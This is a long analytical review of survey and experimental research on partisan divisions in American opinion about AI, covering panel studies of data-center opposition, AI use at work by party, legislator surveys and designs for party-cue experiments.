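P(a person's answers) = Σ over groups [group's share of the public × Π P(each answer, given the group)]

A computer starts with a guess about the groups and calculates how likely each person is to belong to each one. It uses those probabilities to improve its description of the groups, then repeats both steps until the results stop changing. The analyst runs this process with two groups, three groups and so on, and picks the number that describes the answers well without needless complexity.

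As an illustration, imagine two groups of equal size. In one, 80% think AI will help workers and 70% think it will lower prices. In the other, the figures are 20% and 30%. For someone who expects both benefits, the calculation is:

P(first group) = (0.8 × 0.7) ÷ (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.56 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 90%

*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) identifies four groups, which it calls Complementers, Substituters, Skeptics and Uncertains. Complementers see AI as a tool that makes workers more capable, Substituters expect it to replace workers, and Uncertains don't know what to expect. The line between Skeptics and Uncertains is not sharp. Magistro describes Skeptics as highly doubtful of AI's promised effects, while the Russell Sage Foundation's summary of her next project, *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, describes them as lacking decisive views.

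Substituters favored automation taxes, immigration limits and heavy regulation of AI, all of which might delay job losses. Complementers preferred retraining and wage insurance, which help workers adapt. Party played no part in forming the groups, yet they also differed in how they vote. The abstract describes the beliefs as "polarizing voters along existing partisan lines". *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan 2026), a news account of the version in Public Opinion Quarterly, reports that party tends to predict people's positions on regulating the technology.

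None of these accounts gives the share of Democrats and Republicans in each group, so it is unclear how strongly party is related to group membership. The policies suggest that the two are only weakly related. Limits on immigration are more popular among Republicans and regulation of business is more popular among Democrats, so a voter who wants both because AI threatens jobs doesn't clearly fit either party. Canada also has different parties, so it is hard to infer an American party gap from a pooled result.

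### Why the conclusions differ

The simplest explanation for the studies' different results is that they asked about different things. Democrats and Republicans can be equally concerned about AI for different reasons. Suppose that half of each party is worried about AI, but most of the worried Democrats are thinking of wages and most of the worried Republicans are thinking of moral decline. A question about general concern would show no party gap, while questions about the labor market would show a large one. YouGov found differences of this kind when it asked about technology.

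The direction of analysis also differs. Palm and colleagues asked whether party predicts attitudes after accounting for related attitudes. Borwein, Magistro and their co-authors asked whether beliefs about AI predict policy preferences and votes. Both sets of findings can be right if party is related to people's views of markets and innovation, and those views are related to what they expect from AI. In that case, a regression that includes those views attributes the whole association to them rather than to party.

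Combining many answers into one group also cancels out some careless responses, as it did in Abramowitz's political scale, so the groups should correlate with party more strongly than single questions do. With 6,056 respondents, the margin of error is less than half as wide as with 1,330. A relationship too weak for the smaller survey to detect could easily be significant in the larger one, so "already aligned" with party and "not polarized" could describe much the same weak correlation.

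Democrats and Republicans had much the same expectations about their own jobs, which is the strongest reason to doubt that the parties were already divided over who loses from AI. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) reports that in Gallup's surveys of workers through 2025, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought technology or AI was likely to eliminate their job within five years, a difference that was not statistically significant. A revised version adds data from early 2026, by which time a gap of 4.2 points had emerged. The abstract doesn't specify which party was more worried, but it was probably the Democrats, as in Axios's poll on careers and wages. This is only a partial test of the claim about winners and losers, because people can expect AI to replace other workers while feeling safe themselves.

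### A party gap in AI use that disappears

Bloom and Makridis mainly studied who uses AI at work. Their data cover 17,369 employed adults aged 25 to 65, many of whom answered more than once. They assigned each independent to the party that person had most recently named in an earlier survey, and left out those who had never named one. In every survey, a larger share of Democrats than Republicans used AI at least a few times a week. In spring 2024, 13.2% of Democrats and 9.6% of Republicans did (a gap of 3.6 percentage points), compared with 30.1% and 25% in early 2026 (5.1 points).

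It would be easy to conclude that Republicans are more reluctant to use AI. The regressions on the 2024 and 2025 data show otherwise:

| Controls, besides survey date | Party gap in frequent use | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | +4.8 | ±1.6 |
| Age, gender, race, marriage and children | +4.1 | ±1.6 |
| Education | +0.8 | ±1.6 |
| Occupation | +1.6 | ±1.6 |
| Industry | +2.3 | ±1.6 |
| All of these | −2.1 | ±1.8 |

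The effect of education can be checked by hand. In this sample, 57% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans had a college degree, and graduates were 16.2 points more likely to use AI often than people with no college education. Another 23% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans had some college education, which added 5.3 points:

(0.57 − 0.30) × 16.2 + (0.23 − 0.30) × 5.3 ≈ 4.0 points

The 0.8 in the table is the raw gap of 4.8 minus 4.0. With every control included, Democrats were slightly less likely than similar Republicans in similar jobs to use AI often. Bloom and Makridis concluded that the gap reflects where people work and what skills they have. Democrats' jobs were also more suitable for AI, scoring 0.18 standard deviations higher on a measure of exposure to language models, but controlling for industry and education removed almost all of that difference.

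Controlling for education and occupation here is safer than controlling for attitudes in a model of opinion. Few people choose a career because of their party, and most finish their education before AI could have influenced it. The raw gap still has practical consequences because Democrats use AI more at work, whatever the reason.

Democrats' extra experience with AI could hide only a tiny party gap in concern. People who use AI are less worried about it, so Democrats might have been slightly more concerned than Republicans if both had used it equally. About 45% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans used AI at work at least a few times a year. If each user is 0.26 points less concerned on a seven-point scale, as in the May 2024 survey, the 10-percentage-point difference in use would lower average Democratic concern by less than 0.03 points.

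### Party compared with other predictors

Wisconsin's tables allow the fairest comparison, because they give the same answers from the same people by party, gender, age and education. Each figure below is a difference in percentage points:

| Answer | Democrats minus Republicans | Women minus men | Ages 18–25 minus 65+ | Graduates minus high school or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very or extremely risky for society | +1.7 | +5.9 | +13.3 | −0.2 |
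| AI is very or extremely beneficial for society | −1.9 | −7.6 | +3.6 | +7.0 |
| Support federal funding | +9.7 | −13.7 | −9.8 | +19.3 |
| Support industry funding | +4.0 | −14.9 | −13.1 | +21.4 |

Gender predicted all four answers better than party did. Of these traits, education best predicted support for funding, and age best predicted perceived risk. Unlike the gender column, the age and education columns leave out people in the middle, which makes those traits look somewhat more useful for predicting a random person's answer than they are.

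The regressions show the same pattern. Gender had a larger coefficient than party on all four outcomes in the May 2024 survey, and a larger one than ideology on both policies in the AIMS data. Age had a larger coefficient than ideology on support for slowing AI down, but not on support for bans. Frequent use of AI at work differed by about 16 points between people with and without a college degree and by less than 5 between parties, even before any controls.

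Age is a less dependable predictor than these figures suggest, because the direction of its effect varies between surveys. In the Pulse survey of early 2025, people aged 65 and over agreed most with statements about AI's risks. Eight months later, Eom and colleagues found that the youngest adults saw the most risk. Pew's data show concern rising among young adults over this period, which may explain some of the difference, but question wording may also contribute. Women, by contrast, were more negative than men in nearly every survey.

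Perceived risk was a stronger predictor than any demographic trait. Its coefficient for bans was 0.59, and when Bullock and colleagues added it to a model that already included trust, the variance explained rose from 20% to 46%. People who think AI will harm future generations can be expected to want to ban some of it. Perceived risk is closer than party to the opinion being predicted, and researchers can't learn it without asking people about AI.

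Party predicts little about attitudes at any one time, but it is a better predictor of how they change. *Trends in perception of generative AI in healthcare by US adult demographics* compared how groups' views of medical AI shifted between survey years. Four questions covered AI's skill at diagnosis, its ability to avoid bias, and people's comfort with AI-led primary care and therapy. On these questions, the odds of a favorable answer in one party shifted by a factor of 1.69 to 2.11 relative to the other. The significant shifts between age groups were smaller, at 1.60 to 1.68. Republicans probably became relatively more favorable, as they did in Pew's and YouGov's surveys.

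Most of these studies asked about worry, benefits, research or use, and hardly any asked people to judge what the government has done. Party ranks much higher among predictors when people are asked for that judgment. In Annenberg's spring 2026 survey, the party gap on whether government had done "too little" to regulate AI was 24 points, compared with a 16-point gap between people aged 65 and over and those aged 30 to 49.

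## Surveys that interview the same people again

Between early spring and summer 2026, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, so the gap between the parties barely changed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed nearly all the same people both times, so the rise came from individuals changing their minds.

A panel can also show whether people change their views on AI to match their party or choose a party that fits their views, which the single surveys behind most regression studies cannot. The published panels on AI only begin to answer that question.

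### Lenz's three-wave test

In *Follow the Leader?*, the political scientist Gabriel Lenz uses the 1948 presidential election to illustrate the problem. Harry Truman opposed a law restricting labor unions, and his opponent supported it. In a survey that October, about 60% of people who thought unions were doing a fine job intended to vote for Truman, compared with under 30% of those who wanted no unions at all. The survey would show the same pattern whether voters chose the candidate who shared their view of unions or liked Truman for another reason, such as the strong economy, and then adopted his view.

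Lenz calls it leading when voters choose politicians for their policies, and following when voters take their policies from politicians. The three-wave test separates the two by measuring the possible cause before the effect:

1. Interview people before the issue becomes prominent, and record both their view and the politician or party they support.
2. Interview them again, still before anything has happened, to see how much their answers vary anyway.
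3. Interview them a third time, after politicians have taken clear and opposing positions.
4. Check whether views from the first interview predict support for politicians better in the third interview than in the second. If so, people led.
5. Check whether support from the first interview predicts views better in the third interview than in the second. If so, people followed.

With party in place of support for a politician, the two comparisons are:

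leading = correlation(view 1, party 3) − correlation(view 1, party 2)

following = correlation(party 1, view 3) − correlation(party 1, view 2)

Suppose Democratic and Republican leaders take opposite sides on an AI law between the second and third interviews. The figures below are invented. They describe people who, at the first interview, held the view their own party's leaders would later reject.

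| Share of these people who | Second interview | Third interview | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the view their original party's leaders adopted | 20% | 35% | +15 |
| Have moved to the other party | 4% | 5% | +1 |

When these people changed their answers, most moved toward their party leaders' position. But 20% had already given a different answer in the second interview, before the leaders split, perhaps because they misread the question or had no firm view. An analyst with only the first and third interviews would have attributed the full 35% to the leaders' influence.

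Lenz applied such tests to elections, wars and disasters in several countries. Voters judged politicians on performance, such as economic growth. But they rarely switched their vote to a politician who agreed with them on policy, even when they knew where the candidates stood. More often they picked a politician first and then adopted that politician's policies.

Matthews (2017), in *Issue Priming Revisited*, narrowed this conclusion by adding a group Lenz had largely left out, people who in at least one interview did not name a major-party candidate. With them included, data from six national elections gave clear evidence that campaigns lead voters to give more weight to the policy views they already hold. Leading may therefore be most common among people with weak ties to either party.

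Tesler (2015), in *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions*, argues that publicity makes people act on settled opinions but changes unsettled ones to fit older loyalties such as party. *Political Parties as Opinion Leaders*, a Danish study, interviewed people six times around 2010 and 2011, while the main center-right parties made two large policy changes. Public opinion divided along party lines in response. Whether Americans would divide the same way over AI depends partly on how settled their opinions are.

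### Annenberg's two interviews

The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,330 adult citizens between February 17 and March 20, 2026, and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19. Of the first group, 1,241 (93%) took part in both surveys. Annenberg used one earlier measurement of party for both, so each person stayed in the same party group. The party figures below include everyone in each survey, not only the people who answered twice.

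| Answer | Spring: Democrats, Republicans | Gap | Phi | Summer: Democrats, Republicans | Gap | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 45%, 38% | +7 | 0.07 | 41%, 36% | +5 | 0.05 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77%, 53% | +24 | 0.25 | 80%, 58% | +22 | 0.24 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 57%, 39% | +18 | 0.18 | 69%, 54% | +15 | 0.15 |
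| Strongly oppose them | 37%, 24% | +13 | 0.14 | 54%, 36% | +18 | 0.18 |

None of the gaps changed by more than its margin of error, which is roughly 8 to 10 points. The gap on data centers shrank by 3 points when counting all opposition but grew by 5 when counting only strong opposition.

Opposition to local data centers clearly rose, by 11.8 points between the two full samples and by 12.5 points, with a margin of error of 3.6, among people interviewed both times. At least one in eight of those people therefore went from not opposing a local data center to opposing one. Among the same people, the share saying there was "too little" regulation rose by 3.4 points and the share with negative expectations fell by 1.4, but neither change was statistically significant.

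Lenz's argument would predict this for an issue on which leaders don't divide by party. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) notes that New York, led by Democrats, and Texas, led by Republicans, had both paused permits for large data centers. Matthew Levendusky, who helps run the survey, called data centers "almost the antithesis of a partisan issue" in WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says*, and gave Bernie Sanders and Ron DeSantis as an example of politicians who agree.

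Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026), however, describes a collapse in support since January, particularly among Democrats. Its July gap of +20 between Harris and Trump voters is close to Annenberg's summer figure, but the two polls disagree about the start of the year, when Public First's gap was much smaller. Democrats may have turned against data centers a few weeks before Annenberg's first interview, or the difference may come from the wording of the questions.

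Trump ordered a voluntary testing scheme in June, between the two interviews, which may have given Republicans a party cue on regulation. If they had taken the order as a sign that government was doing enough, fewer of them should have said "too little" in the summer, but the share rose by 5 points. This is slight evidence against the idea that respondents follow their party. However, many had probably never heard of the order, and given the margin of error, the party gap could have widened by about 6 points.

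Annenberg also asked about AI's impact over the next ten years in 13 areas, some in spring and some in summer. In every area, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect harm.

| Area | Democrats expecting harm | Republicans expecting harm | Party gap | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 58% | 37% | +21 | 0.21 |
| Employment and jobs | 66% | 50% | +16 | 0.16 |
| The economy | 45% | 30% | +15 | 0.15 |
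| Household utility costs | 45% | 31% | +14 | 0.14 |
| Education and skills | 46% | 33% | +13 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy of news and information | 57% | 45% | +12 | 0.12 |
| Government services | 37% | 26% | +11 | 0.12 |
| Creative arts | 49% | 40% | +9 | 0.09 |
| Privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | +9 | 0.10 |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | +9 | 0.09 |
| Competition with China | 47% | 40% | +7 | 0.07 |
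| Mental health | 52% | 46% | +6 | 0.06 |
| Medical research | 17% | 13% | +4 | 0.06 |

The partisan gap is widest on the environment, as it was when YouGov asked about technology in general. Most of the gaps are wider than the gap of +5 to +7 on AI's overall impact. When people judge AI as a whole, they may consider benefits such as medical research, on which the parties hardly differ.

Annenberg used the repeat interviews to test whether using AI makes people more tolerant of data centers. How much people used AI in spring did not predict whether they opposed data centers in summer, although frequent users were less negative about AI's effect on the country. Annenberg has not published the equivalent test for party.

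### How settled opinions about AI are

For four questions, Annenberg published the correlation between each person's spring and summer answers:

| Question | Correlation between interviews |
|---|---|
| How often they used AI in the past month | 0.66 |
| AI's expected impact on the US | 0.64 |
| How much they had heard about AI | 0.56 |
| New data centers in their area | 0.55 |

Opinions of AI's impact were about as stable as reports of how often people used it, and usage can easily change in four months. The 0.64 figure probably slightly overstates how settled opinions are, because it excludes the 12% of repeat respondents who lacked a usable answer in at least one interview, presumably mostly because they weren't sure.

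The correlation for data centers fell below 1 because people moved by different amounts or in different directions, or answered carelessly. The rise in opposition alone doesn't explain the lower figure, since the correlation would still have been 1 if everyone had moved one step toward opposition.

A person's earlier answer predicts their later one far better than party does. Squaring 0.64 shows that spring answers account for 41% of the variation in summer answers about AI's impact, while party accounts for less than 1% of the variation in whether people expected a negative one. Nor is unreliable answering likely to hide a strong link with party. Even if all the instability were error, and party had a reliability of 0.9, the summer correlation between party and opposition to data centers would rise only from 0.15 to 0.22:

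0.154 ÷ √(0.9 × 0.55) ≈ 0.22

In a classic 1964 study, Converse compared the answers that the same people gave in 1958 and 1960. The correlation between interviews was a little over 0.7 for party identification, but about 0.3 to 0.5 for policy questions such as school desegregation and foreign aid. Robison notes that skeptics still cite unstable opinions and stable party loyalties as evidence that issues play little part in how people vote.

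AI's 0.55 and 0.64 look better than Converse's policy figures, but his interviews were two years apart and he used a rank correlation, which tends to give lower numbers. How AI opinions would compare after two years depends on why the correlation is below 1:

| Explanation for 0.64 after four months | Expected correlation after two years |
|---|---|
| Reliability 0.64, no real change | 0.64 |
| Reliability 0.8, stability 0.8 every four months | 0.8 × 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.21 |

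In the first case, people's opinions on AI would be quite settled, but the questions would be hard to answer consistently. In the second, their opinions would be less stable than almost anything Converse measured. Either way, party identification is probably more stable than opinions on AI, so if the two come to match more closely, it is more likely because people changed their opinions than because they changed party.

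### The Wisconsin election panel

The University of Wisconsin-Madison runs a panel that began before Trump's return to office. It is a national survey despite its name, the Wisconsin Communication and Election Study, and the university ran separate surveys in the Midwest. The Center for Communication and Civic Renewal's *How Americans’ Views Have Changed Under Trump* (2026) describes three waves:

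- October 17 to November 4, 2024: 2,000 adults from YouGov's opt-in panel.
- April and May 2025: 52% of the original respondents, plus new people to restore the sample to 2,000.
- March 23 to April 14, 2026: 41% of the original respondents, again with new people added.

The report gives AI results only for 2026. Respondents rated AI on qualities such as usefulness, accuracy, safety and ethics, and the researchers combined these ratings into a scale from 0 (most negative) to 100 (most positive). Respondents also judged whether the benefits of data centers outweigh the costs.

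| Average score | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 47 | 49 | 51 | −4 |
| Data centers | 29 | 37 | 41 | −12 |

These gaps are in scale points, and they are negative because a high score is favorable. The report doesn't give the spread of the answers, so the correlations are uncertain. If the standard deviation were 25 points for AI and 30 for data centers, the correlations would be about −0.08 and −0.20, similar in strength to Annenberg's spring results.

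The panel has no AI scores from 2024 or 2025, so it can't show whether anyone's view of AI changed. But it shows how quickly partisans can change other answers when the presidency changes hands. The share of Democrats who agreed that things in the country would get worse rose from 35% before the 2024 election to 84% the following spring, while the share of Republicans fell from 56% to 26%. The gap (Democrats minus Republicans) went from −21 to +58 points in about six months. Too few people change party in that time to explain this swing, so most of it must come from individuals changing their answers.

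That makes it more plausible that the reversal in answers to Pew's question about trust in government to regulate AI also came from individuals reacting to a new president. However, no survey has found a link between party and general views of AI nearly as strong as the link between party and how the Wisconsin respondents rated their own family's finances. In October 2024, party alone explained over 20% of the variation in those ratings.

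### Other panels

The best-known academic panel, the *2024 Time Series Study* from the American National Election Studies (ANES), would be ideal for Lenz's test if it had the right questions. It interviewed 5,521 people before the 2024 election and 4,964 of them again afterwards. The pre-election sample included 2,171 people whom ANES had also interviewed in 2016 and 2020, so their party was recorded long before most Americans had a view on AI. But the variable list (ANES, 2025) shows that the pre-election interview covered subjects from abortion to rising temperatures, but not AI.

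The USC Neely Center has used the Understanding America Study, a panel at the University of Southern California, to track AI since September and October 2023, so its baseline dates from around the time of Biden's executive order. The center's index measures how people use AI and what good and bad experiences they have had with it, not what they want government to do. Its summary gives no results by party.

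Pew may already hold the most useful data. Everyone in its June 2026 survey belonged to its standing panel (Pew Research Center, 2026), and it has asked that panel about concern about AI since 2021, so some members must have answered the question several times. Pew publishes each survey as a separate snapshot, but by linking each person's answers across surveys, it could show whether Republicans who were worried in 2021 became less worried or whether some of them stopped being Republicans. For people who answered at least three times, it could also separate measurement error from real change.

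Magistro's new project with Sophie Borwein and the political scientist R. Michael Alvarez could add a panel designed to study attitudes to AI. The Russell Sage Foundation describes four waves of a four-minute YouGov survey over 18 months, with 2,000 people in each wave. The survey will track whether people expect AI to replace workers or help them, whether those beliefs change differently in each party, and whether support for policies such as automation taxes and retraining changes along with those beliefs.

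Neither description specifies whether YouGov will interview the same people each time. If YouGov recruits new people, the project can track how common each belief is in each party, but not who changed their minds. With about 700 respondents in each party, the margin of error on a change in the party gap would be about 9 points. If YouGov returns to the same people, it will lose many of them. The Wisconsin panel also started with 2,000 YouGov respondents and had about 820 left after 18 months. Those who stay may well be more interested in politics, and so more partisan, than those who leave.

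### What two interviews four months apart leave open

Annenberg's panel can't yet show whether party affects people's opinions on AI or the reverse. Its measure of party is fixed, so it can't be used to test whether people change party over AI, and Annenberg hasn't published individual changes separately for Democrats and Republicans. The panel also has only two interviews, so it lacks the earlier period of ordinary change that Lenz's test requires for comparison.

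Timing is also a problem, because the parties' leaders had given voters little to follow on AI by the summer of 2026. The AI bills Democrats plan for 2027 may make the difference between the parties clearer. Annenberg could test whether voters follow their party's leaders by interviewing the same people a third time before the debate over those bills and a fourth time after it, provided it also asked which party they identify with each time.

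Even then, the panel would be much better at detecting people who change their answer to match their party than people who change their party to match their answer. About 420 of the partisans in the spring survey were Democrats who did not say "too little" or Republicans who did. If Democratic leaders campaigned for more regulation and Republican leaders against it, these people would have to change their answer or their party to be in line with their party's leaders. Allowing for some dropouts, a 15-point increase in the share who changed their answer would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

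Party switching is much rarer. In the General Social Survey, about 10% of partisans switched parties over four years. At that rate, fewer than 30 of Annenberg's repeat respondents would switch in a year, and probably hardly any of them because of AI.

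## Surveys of officials and experiments with party cues

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports a survey of state legislators that began in December 2021, nearly a year before the release of ChatGPT. In that survey, 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans favored formal government regulation of AI over softer oversight. Voters can follow their party's leaders only once those leaders visibly differ, and in September 2026 many voters still didn't see a difference. Only 42% of Republicans thought Trump put innovation ahead of safety in AI. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that measures how much naming a party, or Trump, changes Americans' support for an AI policy.

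### How clearly voters see their leaders' positions

Political scientists disagree about whether leaders or voters do more to cause sorting. Saunders contrasts two accounts in *AIPolitics 18*. In the standard account, from Carmines and Stimson's *Issue Evolution* (1989), party leaders took new positions on race after 1964 and voters followed. Saunders and Abramowitz argued that many voters already had consistent views and moved to the party that matched those views as its leaders' positions became clear. In both accounts, the parties' leaders have to take different positions first, so both imply little sorting on AI until voters can see where each party stands.

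*Trump and AI* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters in mid-September about their own priority and the president's. The phi calculation assumes parties of equal size.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I put safety first | 80% | 73% | +7 | 0.08 |
| Trump puts innovation first | 63% | 42% | +21 | 0.21 |
| Trump puts safety first | 3% | 28% | −25 | −0.35 |
| I approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | −36 | −0.43 |

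Most Republicans in this poll wanted safety to come first, and more than a quarter believed Trump did too. Some of them may have assumed that a president they like shares their view. Another 30% weren't sure what he prioritized. Although nearly all Republicans had an opinion on his overall job performance, 42% had none on his handling of AI policy.

Trump sent a blunter signal that month by calling the backlash against AI a Democratic hoax. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, pointed out that 47% of Republicans opposed data centers in polling from the same week. Republican voters would also have heard other views from their party. In *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026), ABC News described Trump as at odds with many of the party's candidates.

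Democratic leaders were also divided. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused new data centers for one year. Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator who worked with her on the pause, had earlier wanted a three-year pause. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) treats their negotiations as an early test of whether the party's two wings can agree.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

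Sophia Hatz and her co-authors surveyed 524 local US officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Republicans were less supportive of AI regulation, with a coefficient of −0.363 on party. Party ran from 0 to 2, with Democrats at the bottom and Republicans at the top, so the full difference between them is twice the coefficient:

Democrats minus Republicans = 2 × 0.363 ≈ 0.73 scale points

Questions of this kind usually have five answers, from strong opposition to strong support. On such a scale, the 0.73-point gap between Republican and Democratic officials is about 18% of the range. A gap that size would result if nearly three in four Republican officials answered one step lower than a Democratic counterpart and the rest answered the same. If the standard deviation were 1.2 points and the parties were equal in size, the correlation with party would be about 0.30.

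A majority of Republican officials supported regulation by 2023, after a marked rise from the year before. The gap between the parties did not change detectably, so Democratic support may have risen too. But the surveys could easily have missed a moderate change in the gap. If they included about 200 officials from each party a year, the margin of error on that change would be roughly 13 percentage points.

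The public was about as divided in 2021, when Pew found a party gap of at least 25 points (a phi of about 0.25) on whether government would do too little. The gap shrank to 9 points by 2024 because Republican voters moved in the same direction as Republican local officials. In those years Republican voters worried more about AI than Democrats did, as Tech Brew (2025) also noted, but were less willing to have government act.

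### State legislators

Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all legislators. The phi in the table is based on approximate counts of 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | +36 | 0.35 |
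| Risks outweigh benefits: police use | 51% | 18% | +33 | 0.34 |
| Prefer formal regulation to softer approaches | 67% | 38% | +29 | 0.27 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automation of jobs | 30% | 18% | +12 | 0.14 |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% | +9 | 0.09 |
| Social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | +6 | 0.06 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: personalized recommendations | 53% | 48% | +5 | 0.05 |
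| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% | −3 | −0.03 |

Because the survey included so few Democrats, the margin of error on each gap is about 17 points. The first three gaps are clearly real, but the others could be zero or quite large, so they are weak evidence for Jacobson and colleagues' description of agreement between the parties on privacy and ethical risk. The survey also found that 65% of legislators wanted to start regulating immediately, with no significant difference by party, but it could have missed a sizable difference for the same reason.

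Partisan divisions among legislators don't always match those among the public. Democratic legislators were far warier than Republicans of police use of AI. But among ordinary Americans, according to research that Jacobson and colleagues cite, Democrats are more willing than Republicans to accept controversial police uses such as predicting where crime will happen. If voters simply copied their representatives, Democrats should be less willing to accept these uses.

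### Four triggers of partisan division

Jacobson and colleagues also traced four AI laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022. They argue that four features of a bill can trigger a party divide:

- **The definition of the problem.** Idaho's 2019 bill on algorithms that help judges decide whom to release before trial originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents denied that there was any racial bias to fix. The Republican sponsor dropped the requirement and argued for transparency alone, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously.
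- **The policy tool.** In 2019 Illinois required employers to tell applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to assess video interviews. Both parties supported it. Two years later an amendment made some employers report applicants' race and ethnicity. It had no enforcement provisions, but a small block of Republicans voted against it.
- **The people who take part.** Colorado's 2021 bill on insurance pricing set twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups against ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce. It passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics supported a Colorado bill on facial recognition and only two industry witnesses opposed it. Republicans split.
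- **The policy area.** The facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which kept the debate from becoming another fight about criminal justice. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", meaning that sponsors look for the policy area where a bill will meet least resistance.

Industry does not always push Republicans away from regulation. In Idaho, the trade association for bail insurers helped draft the bill because the algorithms threatened their business.

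The cases illustrate the triggers but can't show which matters most. Colorado's two bills differed in the problem, the tool, the witnesses and the policy area, so any of these differences could explain why one divided the parties more. All four bills became law, and bills that failed may have divided legislators for other reasons. Polls of the public give some independent support for the first trigger. In YouGov's 2026 survey on technology, the party gap was 26 points on discrimination but 9 on human extinction.

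The bills that Democrats plan for 2027 would test the second trigger. Voters of both parties widely support independent testing, but legislators divided in 2022 over the use of legal requirements.

### Votes and bills

Roll-call votes record what legislators do when a decision has consequences. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) separated state AI bills that protect consumers from those that promote economic development. Democrats and liberal legislators were more likely to vote for consumer protection. They concluded that traditional political divisions might be extending to AI.

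There seems to be no comparable study of votes in 2025 and 2026. Evidence on who introduces bills is harder to interpret because legislators can introduce bills to fund AI as easily as bills to restrict it, so the number of bills does not measure disagreement. Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* found that the most active states in introducing AI bills were Democratic-leaning ones with young populations and high-income ones with Democratic governors. In Congress, Heonuk Ha's research found Democrats more active than Republicans and more positive in promoting AI, according to the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025).

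The White House had its own reason to stress division. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, cited 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2026 as evidence that each state was regulating AI differently. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or consensus* disputed that description, though the institute campaigns for the states' right to pass such laws. The Senate's vote on the moratorium was 99–1, so party did not predict how senators voted.

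### How a party-cue experiment works

Officials' positions show which cues voters might receive, and an experiment can measure how those cues affect their opinions. The researcher describes the same policy to everyone but randomly assigns each person a version that names no sponsor, a Democratic sponsor or a Republican sponsor. Any systematic difference in the answers then comes from what people were told about the sponsor.

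cue effect on gap = gap with sponsor − gap without sponsor

These invented results are for a bill that requires safety tests:

| Version | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Party gap | Cue effect on gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sponsor | 70% | 62% | +8 | |
| Democratic sponsor | 76% | 50% | +26 | +18 |
| Republican sponsor | 60% | 70% | −10 | −18 |

Compared with the version that named no sponsor, a Democratic sponsor raised support by 6 points among Democrats and lowered it by 12 among Republicans, so most of the effect came from people rejecting the other side. Without that version, a researcher would see a 36-point swing in the gap between the parties but could not tell how much of it each sponsor caused.

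Such experiments need large samples. If 300 people from each party read each version, for a total of 1,800 partisans, the margin of error on a cue effect of this kind is almost 11 points before any weighting. To detect a 5-point effect four times out of five, a researcher would need about 16,500 partisans.

### Experiments on AI

The experiments on AI so far have varied the message, the messenger or the party accused of misusing AI, but none has reported how a party's endorsement changes support for the same AI policy.

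In the largest experiment, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, including 3,979 Americans, in the weeks before the 2024 election. Some respondents read no statement, while others read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement on AI and automation from a fictitious politician with no party. Those who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. All respondents then said whether politicians should intervene.

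| Statement | Effect on the share wanting intervention |
|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points |

The effects did not differ significantly by political ideology or country. A message without a party label therefore seems to change opinion on the left and right by similar amounts, which would leave the party gap roughly unchanged. Battiston and colleagues also found that the optimistic and balanced statements made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. They suggest this helps explain why politicians had not campaigned on AI.

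In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) told 2,142 Americans about AI's good or bad effects on the environment. Hearing about the good effects lowered support for regulation. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message made hardly any difference, but neither represents a party. In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) randomized both message and source in a US survey on racial bias, automation and language models. Their abstract doesn't report results.

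*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports an experiment in which some people were told about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republican candidates. They were then asked about regulation and a moratorium. This design tests whether partisans excuse their own side's misconduct, but it can't show how people respond when a party endorses a rule. In one group of 1,477 respondents, who on average liked Republicans much more than Democrats, 41% wanted to halt powerful AI immediately.

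Polls that mention Trump or other public figures, such as ARI's (2026), lack the necessary comparison. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, tested quotations from Senator Josh Hawley, Sacks, Pope Leo and others. Each speaker said something different, so a quotation could have been popular because of its speaker or its words.

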